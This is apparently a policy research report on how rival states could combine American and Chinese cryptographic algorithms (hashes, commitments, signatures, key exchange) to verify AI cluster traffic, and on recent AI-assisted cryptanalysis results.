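Cankaya's working paper does not specify a hash function or signature scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses SHA-256 to estimate storage and calls SHA3-256 a natural choice for fast hardware. Twelve SHA-3 circuits could hash about 410 gigabits per second using roughly 13% of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. Neither paper discusses whose national standard the two states should use. Baker and colleagues' protocol for signed certificates does not name an algorithm either, and their discussion of untrusted suppliers is about hardware and software.

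Both named functions are American standards, which Chinese law might not accept on their own. The chip has spare capacity, so computing a Chinese hash as well would probably add little overhead.

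## Can rivals use both sides' algorithms together and trust neither?

For most functions, two states can combine an American and a Chinese algorithm so that the result is secure if at least one of the algorithms is, and the states don't have to agree on which one. This is easy for hashes, signatures and shared keys. Commitments need more care, because the obvious combinations leave either the prover or the verifier exposed. Some protocols for computing on secret data may need a third algorithm.

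Cryptographers call such a construction a combiner. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (k, n)-robust combiner as one that takes n candidate schemes for a task and performs it securely if at least k of them are secure. Two rival states want k = 1 and n = 2, so that the result is secure if either side's scheme is. Engineers were already using the idea in an early version of TLS, the protocol for web traffic, which derived its keys with both MD5 and SHA-1 so that the keys would stay safe if either hash function remained secure.

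### Two hashes of every record

If the recording device publishes both the SHA-256 and SM3 hashes of each record, a prover who wants to swap a record needs a different one that matches both hashes. The two records would then collide under both functions. So the prover can't make the swap as long as nobody can find collisions in at least one of them.

The pair takes up 64 bytes, and simple ways to shorten it lose the guarantee. If the device computes SHA-256 of the SM3 hash, any collision in SM3 is also a collision in the result. If it XORs the two hashes, a malicious designer could in principle have built one function to cancel the other. Theorists have proved that no general-purpose combiner can have a much shorter output than the pair.

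Finding a collision in a good 512-bit hash should take about 2^256 attempts. Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004) showed that it takes far fewer when the 512 bits come from joining the outputs of two 256-bit hashes. The attack works on functions that process a message block by block, as SM3 and SHA-256 do.

1. Starting from SM3's initial state, the attacker finds two 64-byte blocks that lead to the same new state. This takes about 2^128 attempts.
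2. The attacker finds another such pair starting from the new state, and continues until there are 128 pairs.
3. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2^128 different messages of 8,192 bytes, all with the same SM3 hash. The total cost so far is 128 × 2^128, or 2^135.
4. The attacker computes the SHA-256 hashes of these messages. With 2^128 of them, there is a reasonable chance that two match, and a few more pairs of blocks make it almost certain.

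If someone found a fast way to make SM3 collisions from any internal state, the first three steps would take almost no work. The attack would then take about 2^128 attempts, the same as for SHA-256 alone. Joux advised people to assume that the pair is only as secure as the better function. Adding Streebog-256 as a third hash would raise the work from 2^135 to only about 2^142. But 2^128 attempts are already infeasible, and the pair still gives the rival states the protection they want against one bad function.

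Using both functions can protect secrets less well than using the stronger one alone. If one function is easy to reverse and there are few possible records, an attacker can use that function to recover a candidate record and the other to confirm it.

### A commitment that protects both parties

Adding a random number to the record makes the record harder to guess, but it does not guarantee that the hash hides it. Halevi and Micali point out in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* that a function can resist collisions and still leak part of its input. For example, a function could output the first ten bits of a record followed by the record's SHA-256 hash. It would reveal those ten bits, but finding a collision would be as hard as it is for SHA-256. Publishing two hashes therefore binds the prover to the record if either function resists collisions,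 but it reveals whatever either function leaks.

Splitting the record between the two schemes has the opposite effect. The prover picks a random string as long as the record, XORs it with the record to get a second string, and commits to each string with a different scheme. If the record is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the second string is 1101. Each string is random on its own, so a verifier who can read one commitment before it is opened learns nothing about the record. But a prover who can open one commitment to a different value can change the record. For example, opening the second string as 1100 would change the record from 1011 to 1010.

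*Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners* (Herzberg, 2002) found a similar trade-off between using two commitment schemes side by side and using one to commit to the output of the other. Herzberg also designed combiners that preserve both binding and hiding. The efficient one that Harnik and colleagues cite needs three schemes, at least two of which must be sound, so the rivals would need a third.

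Halevi and Micali's own scheme, from 1996, suggests a way to manage with two hash functions, because its hiding does not depend on the quality of the hash. Let H be a hash function with a k-bit output. To commit to a record M, the prover does the following:

1. Compute s = H(M).
2. Choose a random string r of 6k + 4 bits and publish y = H(r).
3. Choose a random table of bits, A, with k rows and 6k + 4 columns. Publish A and b = s ⊕ Ar, where Ar is the k-bit result of multiplying the table by r modulo 2.

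To open the commitment, the prover reveals M and r. The verifier checks that H(r) = y and that Ar ⊕ b = H(M).

To open one commitment to two different records, a prover would have to find a collision in H. If the two openings used different values of r, those values would collide, because both hash to y. If they used the same r, Ar ⊕ b would be the same both times, so the two records would collide.

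The record stays hidden because Ar masks s. Since y is only k bits long, it can reveal at most k bits of information about r, which has 6k + 4 bits. Multiplying r by the random table A condenses the remaining uncertainty into k bits that are almost perfectly random. Halevi and Micali proved that the distributions of commitments to any two records differ by less than 2^-k. The proof depends only on the length of H's output, and it holds against a verifier with unlimited computing power.

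Now let H join the outputs of SHA-256 and SM3, so that k is 512. If either function is sound, collisions in H are hard to find, so the commitment is binding. The hiding proof covers every function with a 512-bit output, so the record stays hidden even if both functions leak. This is a deduction from the two results, and engineers would still have to turn it into a tested design. It suits AI verification well because hiding usually has to last longer than binding.

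With a compact kind of table that Halevi and Micali recommend, the commitment takes 4,611 bits (577 bytes), most of which describe the table. The prover could generate one random table and reuse it with a new r each time, leaving 128 bytes per commitment. Reuse does not affect the binding argument and weakens the hiding only negligibly. The prover should also supply r, since a tap that chose r itself could hide a message in b. The prover can then recompute every value the tap sends out.

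### Signatures

To combine signatures, the device signs each message with both algorithms, and the verifier accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both algorithms. If the verifier ever accepts one signature alone, perhaps because the equipment that produces the other is out of order, a forger needs to break only one.

Pairing SM2 with the American ECDSA would guard against a flaw in either curve, but a quantum computer would break both. Wang reports that Tongsuo, Ant Group's cryptographic library, already offers a joint signature from SM2 and ML-DSA-65, one of NIST's post-quantum schemes. Against an attacker with a quantum computer, the joint signature is only as secure as the American algorithm.

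Two signatures also give a dishonest device more room for hidden messages. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 50 times as long as an SM2 signature and also depends on numbers the signer chooses, so it could hide far more. Signing only an hourly summary would limit the two signatures to a combined 81 kilobytes a day, but the states would still need the remedies for subliminal channels.

### Encrypting twice

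A sender can encrypt a message with SM4 and then encrypt the result with AES. The two keys must be independent, because with a shared key, a maliciously designed second cipher could undo the first.

*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) showed that two layers of encryption are at least as strong as the first cipher but can be weaker than the second. An attacker who could break both layers together could also break the first cipher alone, by adding a second layer with a key of their own and then running the attack. This argument does not work for the second cipher, which might protect ordinary text well but fail on some unusual kind of input. A bad first cipher could turn ordinary text into that kind of input.

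Modern ciphers have to resist attackers who choose the texts to be encrypted, which removes most of this problem. Such an attacker can apply the first layer to their own texts and then attack the second cipher directly. Herzberg proved that two layers are secure in this setting if either cipher is. They can still fail if an attacker can alter encrypted messages and have them decrypted. For instance, the outer cipher might ignore an extra bit, so a slightly altered message still decrypts to the original text. Devices should therefore authenticate the whole encrypted message.

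If the states cannot agree on whose cipher goes first, they can split the text into two random shares and encrypt each share with a different cipher. This doubles the length, but the order no longer matters.

### Agreeing on a shared key

Tongsuo also combines the SM2 curve with the American ML-KEM-768. Yang (2025), in *Hybrid Post-quantum Key Exchange SM2-MLKEM for TLSv1.3*, describes the procedure. The client sends one public key for each method. The server replies with its own key on the SM2 curve and an ML-KEM secret that only the client can unwrap. Each method gives both sides a 32-byte secret, and TLS derives the encryption keys from the two secrets joined together. (It uses only SM2's curve, and not China's own key exchange protocol.)

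Millerjord and Steckel (2025) explain in *Split-key PRFs and a new notion for hybrid KEM security* that the function that mixes the secrets must also produce output that looks random as long as any one of the secrets is unknown. TLS uses a single hash function for this, so the states would again have to decide whose hash to trust. They could instead run the exchange twice, derive one key with SHA-256 and another with SM3, and XOR the results. The devices should also generate fresh public keys for the combination, because *Split-key PRFs and extended hybrid security for KEM combiners* notes that an earlier security proof did not cover keys that are also used separately.

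The combination of ML-KEM and SM2 has an official identification number, but the draft that describes it expired in May 2026. The IETF's approved standard, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, pairs ML-KEM with three other curves instead.

A quantum computer would break the SM2 half, leaving only ML-KEM. *Post-quantum Hybrid ECDHE-SCloud+ Key Exchange for TLS 1.3* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes reversing the national roles by combining the Chinese scheme Scloud+ with curves already common in the West, including two of NIST's. In that design, only Scloud+ would withstand a quantum computer. Rivals who want post-quantum protection from both sides' algorithms would have to combine ML-KEM with Scloud+.

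### Choosing the sample together

The two states also have to choose which records to check in a way that neither can steer. As with jointly generated constants, each side commits to a random string, and once both commitments are public, both sides reveal their strings and XOR them to select the records. Choosing 3,000 records out of a trillion takes 40 bits per record, so each string needs only 15,000 bytes, and the states don't need an algorithm to expand a shorter one.

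Each side should include its name in what it commits to. Otherwise one side could cheat by copying the other's commitment and later its string, and the XOR would always be zero.

A harder problem is that whoever reveals last sees the result first and can void an unfavorable draw by claiming that a computer has crashed. Suppose a sample has a 95% chance of catching the prover. If the prover can void one draw and try again, its chance of escape rises from 5% to almost 10%. With up to 20 draws, its chance is 64%.

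The prover should therefore reveal its string first, when it cannot yet know the result, and the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection. The verifier then reveals last, so it could keep voiding draws, by withholding its string, until the sample includes a record it particularly wants examined. To discourage this, the agreement could cancel the verifier's checks for that period if it does not reveal its string. The agreement could instead use a timed commitment, which the other side can open by itself after a long computation, but this relies on estimating how fast that side's computers are.

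### Proofs and joint computation

A prover could show compliance with two zero-knowledge proofs from different systems. The verifier would then accept a false claim only if both systems were unsound. But both proofs use the same secret record, so a flaw in either system could leak it. If both proofs needed the same amount of computation, the 100 chips in Cankaya's example could check only about 5,400 requests a day, instead of 11,000 with one proof.

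Halevi and Micali's commitment avoids this conflict in principle. Older proof methods that use it reveal almost nothing even to a verifier with unlimited computing power, and a cheating prover would have to find a hash collision. If the commitment used SHA-256 and SM3 side by side, the proof would protect the verifier as long as either hash was collision resistant. But these general methods are too slow for large AI models. Faster systems such as zk-STARKs also rely on hashes, but they usually use a hash to generate the verifier's random questions, which requires more than collision resistance. The verifier could send its own questions instead.

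Combining both sides' algorithms is harder when the two sides compute jointly on data that each keeps secret from the other. Many protocols for this use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender must not learn which one, and the receiver must learn nothing about the other.

Harnik and colleagues showed that the most natural type of combiner for two oblivious transfer schemes, in which each party sees every message the schemes produce, cannot exist. Such a combiner would still work when one scheme protected only the sender and the other only the receiver. Schemes that weak need no cryptography, because one party can see both parties' inputs and carry out the transfer. The combiner would then produce secure oblivious transfer without any cryptography, which is impossible. They did find an efficient combiner for three schemes, of which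 two must be secure, so the two states might need an algorithm from a third country for oblivious transfer.

### What combining costs

| Function | One algorithm | Both together | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256: 32 bytes | With SM3: 64 bytes | Hashing all the traffic again |
| Commitment | SHA-256: 32 bytes | Halevi and Micali's scheme: 577 bytes, or 128 with a fixed table | Second hash, plus about 1.6 million one-bit multiplications |
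| Signature | SM2: 64 bytes | With ML-DSA-65: 3,373 bytes | One more signature |
| Encryption | Length of the text | About the same | Encrypting again |
| Shared key | ML-KEM-768: 2,272 bytes | With the SM2 curve: 2,402 bytes | One elliptic-curve exchange |
| Shared key | ML-KEM-768: 2,272 bytes | With Scloud+: 24,240 bytes | About 4.9 million processor cycles to wrap and unwrap, plus key generation |

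Only the hashes and commitments grow with the traffic. If each group contains 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, a busy 400-gigabit link carries about 333,000 groups per second. Two hashes per group add up to 1.8 terabytes a day. The 128-byte commitments add 3.7 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the traffic. Larger groups would reduce both totals. Halevi and Micali's scheme needs little more than one multiplication per bit of traffic, which suits simple hardware.

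### What combining cannot fix

A combination gives no guarantee if both algorithms fail. Early TLS used MD5 and SHA-1 together, but they descended from the same older design, and Wang Xiaoyun's team found attacks on both within about a year. SM3 closely resembles SHA-256, so a new technique might work on both. Even then, an attacker would have to make the two attacks work on the same pair of records, and Joux left open whether that is possible in general. ML-KEM and Scloud+ share a similar risk because both are lattice schemes.

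Every added algorithm also adds code. If one program holds both halves of a shared key, a memory bug in the SM2 code could expose the ML-KEM secret as well. Harnik and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to software by combining versions from several suppliers, in the hope that at least one is correct. For hashes, Cankaya's comparison of separately built devices already does this, provided that every device computes both functions. But with this method, either side can easily halt the inspection by making its own chip fail. Comparing outputs also can't show whether a chip has secretly copied a private key or the random string used in a commitment.

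## Which algorithms come closest to being acceptable to both sides?

SHA-3 is the best single candidate for hashing records, and hash-based signatures are the best for signing them. AES is about as acceptable, but AI verification needs little encryption. SHA-256 and SM3, if used alone, would each be hard for one side to accept. AI models have begun to find flaws that experts had missed for years, so an algorithm's age is now weaker evidence of its strength.

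### Five tests

The disputes at ISO and the research on backdoors suggest what a candidate should offer:

- The designers have explained their choices.
- Researchers from both sides have attacked the algorithm in public for many years.
- The designers came from neither state, or from several.
- Every constant has an explanation that outsiders can check.
- Engineers on each side can easily write their own version.

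Public analysis should count most, because a well-explained algorithm can still be weak. Simplicity also matters, because a coding mistake can ruin a sound design. In November 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported such a mistake in the official code for DRS, a signature scheme once entered in NIST's post-quantum competition. The programmers had typed "&" where they meant "&&", which let anyone with the public key forge signatures in under a second. Hash functions are easier to check because each input has one correct output, so two teams can write their own versions and compare millions of results.

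| Algorithm | Design explained | Public analysis | Designers | Unexplained constants | Easy to implement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | No | 25 years, both sides | NSA | Rotation distances | Yes | Only with a Chinese hash |
| SHA-3 | Yes | 18 years, both sides | Belgian-led team | None | Yes | Best single hash |
| AES | Yes | 28 years, both sides | Two Belgians | None | Yes, in hardware | Acceptable |
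| SM3 | Partly | 16 years, few recent attacks | Chinese team | Starting state | Yes | Only with another hash |
| Streebog | No | 14 years, fewer researchers | FSB and InfoTeCS | S-box | Yes | Only as an extra hash |
| ML-KEM | Yes | 9 years, both sides | Largely European team | None | Harder | Only with an unstructured scheme |
| ML-DSA | Yes | 9 years, both sides | Largely European team | None | Harder | Second choice for signing |
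| Hash-based signatures | Yes | Over 40 years for the basic idea | Several countries | None beyond the hash | Fairly | Best for signing |

SHA-3's designers worked for European chip companies and explained their choices during an open competition. The algorithm's constants follow simple rules. For example, the rotation distances are the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, modulo 64. By 2022, published collision attacks had reached only six of its 24 rounds, and researchers in China had contributed to them.

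The NSA never published a full rationale for the design of SHA-256. But researchers in China hold the record for collision attacks on it, so it has faced serious attempts to break it from the Chinese side. Beijing could reasonably accept SHA-256 if it were used together with a Chinese hash, but not on its own.

SM3 has the same problem in reverse, since its drafters included people from a Chinese military university and nobody has explained how its starting state was chosen. Pairing SM3 with SHA-3 would be better than pairing it with SHA-256, which it resembles. Each government would still have a function it has standardised itself.

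Streebog does not meet the standard of being acceptable to both sides because its designers have never convincingly explained its S-box. If Russia joined an agreement, the devices could also publish a Streebog hash alongside the main one, which would not make records any easier to swap.

AES passes every test. Leading Chinese cryptographers have tried to break it, including Wang Xiaoyun, who led the design of SM3 and co-wrote a 2014 attack on nine of the 12 rounds of AES-192. Software versions of AES that use lookup tables can leak the key through timing, but chips with built-in AES avoid this.

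ML-KEM and ML-DSA were chosen through an open competition, and each public key contains its own random seed, so neither side has to trust a large fixed table. But both algorithms use structured lattices, and Anthropic said its November quantum algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Rivals should therefore combine ML-KEM with an unstructured scheme. They may not need ML-DSA, since hash-based signatures can do the same job without lattices.

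### What people use when they have a choice

Chinese programmers use foreign post-quantum algorithms without apparent reluctance. openHiTLS, a Chinese open-source library, supports ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA as well as the Chinese Scloud+. Wang reports that Tongsuo even uses the ML-KEM code written by the algorithm's designers. Reusing that code does not produce an independent implementation, but it suggests that Tongsuo's engineers were not worried about a deliberate weakness hidden in it.

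Some Western software and chips also support Chinese and Russian algorithms. OpenSSL, the library on which Tongsuo is based, has included SM2, SM3 and SM4 since 2018. It dropped its outdated GOST code in 2016, and a separate project now maintains GOST support. The Linux kernel added Streebog in 2019, and Li and colleagues tested their signatures on an Intel processor with SM4 instructions. Such support is weak evidence of trust, because programmers and chipmakers usually add national algorithms for customers whose governments require them.

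In March 2022, after foreign certificate authorities stopped serving some sanctioned Russian websites, the Russian government set up its own authority. Its main root certificate used RSA and SHA-256, both American algorithms, so that ordinary browsers could process it. For public websites, at least, Russia seems to have worried more about depending on foreign authorities than about a backdoor in foreign algorithms.

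### Who attacks whose designs?

Chinese researchers regularly publish attacks on foreign algorithms. In January 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and China Telecom's quantum company published *Breaking the KAZ Suite* (Huang, Li et al., 2026), which broke all four schemes submitted to MySEAL 2.0, Malaysia's programme for choosing national algorithms. Each attack took less than a second on a laptop, even at the highest security level.

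Three of the four schemes calculate modulo a product of consecutive small primes, which lets an attacker split one large problem into many small ones. Suppose the modulus is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 and someone publishes 2^x = 1,822, keeping x secret. Dividing 1,822 by the four primes leaves remainders of 2, 2, 7 and 2. A few trials with each prime then show that x leaves remainders of 1, 1, 7 and 1 when divided by 4, 3, 10 and 12. The only number below 60 that fits is 37. Powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps modulo 5,005, so 37 works in place of x even if x was larger.

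Huang and colleagues used this method to recover the private keys of the key agreement scheme and the KEM. They needed only two signatures to find the newer signature scheme's key, and they could forge signatures for the older scheme without finding its key.

KAZ comes from Malaysia, which is not a party to the rivalry between the United States and China, so it would have scored well on neutrality. But an agreement that chose it for that reason would have had no security. The amount of analysis an algorithm has received should therefore count for more than the nationality of its designers.

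Chinese researchers have also attacked candidates in NIST's competition. Wang lists a 2021 attack that forged a signature for LUOV, a second-round candidate, in 210 minutes, and later work that weakened the encryption scheme BIKE. MiniMax found a flaw in the code for LAC, a Chinese design, that defeats its protection against attackers who can submit altered messages. Because researchers on both sides publish attacks like these, an easily found flaw in a prominent algorithm is unlikely to stay hidden for long. It is less clear whether a result would be published if a government wanted to keep it secret.

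### Why hash-based signatures fit

The commitments to AI traffic already depend on a hash function. A hash-based signature needs no other mathematical assumption, whereas SM2 also needs one about elliptic curves and ML-DSA needs one about lattices. Each state can also choose its own hash. NIST's SLH-DSA can use the SHA-2 family or a close relative of SHA-3, the Russian Hypericum uses Streebog, and a Chinese version could use SM3. The states could require two signatures on each message, one with each side's hash.

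SLH-DSA, Hypericum and China's SPHINCS-α are variants of one design, which joins one-time keys in trees of hashes and uses hash chains to shorten the one-time signatures. To prepare a key for one digit between 0 and 15, the signer hashes a secret 15 times and publishes the final value. To sign a 5, the signer reveals the value after five hashes, and the verifier hashes it ten more times to check that the result matches the published value.

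Anyone could hash the value revealed for a 5 once more and present the result as the value for a 6. SLH-DSA prevents this by also signing a checksum that falls when the message digits rise. A forger who raised a message digit would have to lower a checksum digit, which means running the hash backwards. SPHINCS-α instead converts each message into digits with a fixed sum, so raising one digit requires lowering another.

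The fixed sum wastes less space. With four chains and digits from 0 to 3, a checksum takes up two of the chains and leaves room for only 16 different messages. But 44 sequences of four such digits add up to 6, so the Chinese method can sign 44 messages with the same chains. According to Wang, its designers proved that no one-time signature built from trees in this way can be smaller. The sizes in bytes are:

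| Target strength | SLH-DSA, small | SPHINCS-α, small | SLH-DSA, fast | SPHINCS-α, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 7,856 | 6,880 | 17,088 | 16,720 |
| 192 bits | 16,224 | 14,568 | 35,664 | 34,896 |
| 256 bits | 29,792 | 27,232 | 49,856 | 49,312 |

Hypericum's signatures are also thousands of bytes long. Even the largest signature in the table would add only 1.2 megabytes a day if a recording device signed a summary once an hour.

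Hidden messages are a more serious problem. SLH-DSA puts a random value in each signature, and its public key fixes only the topmost tree, so a dishonest device could hide many secret bits in its signatures. LMS and XMSS, two older hash-based schemes that Alibaba's test server also supports, can use a single tree, in which case the public key fixes every one-time key in advance. If the agreement also fixed the random value that these schemes normally add, the device would have only one valid signature for each message and position in the tree, unless it could find collisions. The prover could check that the device used the positions in order.

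That would give rivals a signature that has almost no room for hidden messages and should also withstand a quantum computer. A tree with 2^20 one-time keys would last about 120 years at one signature an hour, and its LMS signatures can be as short as 1,772 bytes. However, the device must never lose track of which keys it has used, because reusing one can let someone forge a signature. SLH-DSA avoids this risk, so it suits offices that sign documents on ordinary computers.

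### What AI has found so far

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in NIST's competition. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, by spotting a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

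The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that the attack on HAWK used known tools more thoroughly and needed no new mathematics. He expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes, which need neat mathematical structure, than against block ciphers and hash functions, which designers deliberately make messy. Aumasson (2026) goes further in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* and predicts that language models will not break any established scheme. He says BLAKE3, a hash function he helped design, has no simpler description than its long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations.

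Aumasson's argument favours SHA-256, SHA-3 and SM3 over lattice-based schemes, and it counts against Streebog, whose S-box has a short description. He makes an exception for hash functions such as Poseidon, which are given a simple algebraic form to make zero-knowledge proofs faster. States that used such a function to prove compliance would lose much of the protection that messiness gives.

But another of Anthropic's results should slightly reduce confidence in messiness. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher, also consists of additions, rotations and XORs. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of texts. The model found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. In a single project, 13-round LEA went from safe in practice to breakable, although full LEA and full AES remain unbroken.

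MiniMax used an unreleased model to find collisions in two hash functions that lost the SHA-3 competition. Finding a collision took 0.045 seconds for Waterfall-256 and at most 2.3 seconds for Blender-256. Nobody had previously produced a collision for Waterfall or broken Blender's full design, probably because few people had tried hard after the competition.

A long, well-funded AI search that fails to break full AES is new evidence in its favour. The lack of recent progress against SM3 is now weaker evidence of its security, because a model might do in a week what nobody attempted in 13 years. Both states would be wise to pay for public AI attacks on every candidate before they sign anything. A hundred attempts on each of the table's eight entries, at the price of the HAWK attempt, would cost $80 million.

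Checking the results could take longer than producing them. The model needed about a week to find its attack on seven rounds of AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it. The states should test the finished protocol as well as the algorithms in it. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents found failures in eight published constructions, including a lattice-based commitment that the party who made it could open to any message. None of these failures came from a break in the underlying mathematical assumption.

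### What might a government already know?

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the NSA did not say which systems were affected or what the discoveries were. Three days later, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that AI companies had confirmed flaws and were working with the government to address them.

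Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written in November that he was "virtually certain" AI labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Either way, Washington has said publicly that it knows of weaknesses it has not described, which gives a Chinese negotiator reason to believe that the US is ahead.

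Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of US classified and military networks to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. It left the lattice standards unchanged and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. This is some evidence that the NSA knows of no practical attack on any of these, since such an attack would put its own secrets at great risk. The NSA also told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Cryptocurrencies mostly rely on elliptic-curve signatures, as SM2 does, so this is at most a weak warning about SM2.

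None of this rules out a secret collision attack on a hash function. China could have one too, since MiniMax also keeps its strongest cryptanalytic model private. A state can use such a secret without revealing it. Birch gives the example of the British in 1917, who leaked a decoded German telegram so that it seemed to come from a Mexican telegraph office and Germany would not suspect that its code had been broken. The best protection is a design that makes a secret attack of little use, such as starting each hash with a number the prover cannot predict.

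An independent group might also learn of attacks early. Cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November amid rumours of AI breakthroughs (Otto 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). A similar group with American and Chinese members could assess new attacks for the parties to an agreement, but it would see only what companies and governments chose to submit.

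A fast way to solve every problem whose answer is easy to check would break all the candidates in the table, and choosing another algorithm would not help. Finding one would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Even a proof that P = NP might not give a method fast enough to use.

### Is any neutral choice politically possible?

One objection is that governments don't choose cryptography on its merits. Each country's law favours algorithms that its own authorities have approved, and officials could look weak if they adopted a rival's standard. This applies even to SHA-3, which is a NIST standard. Another concern is that a participant could place a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

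This objection is strong against any single algorithm, and the American announcement in December strengthened it. It is much weaker against a combination of one algorithm from each side, because neither government would have to declare the other's algorithm safe. Each would only have to let its devices run both algorithms, which might require a small change in the law. Officials in both countries could also tell critics at home that the inspection relied on their own national standard.

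Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing a hash function should be easier, since anyone can already download the full specification.
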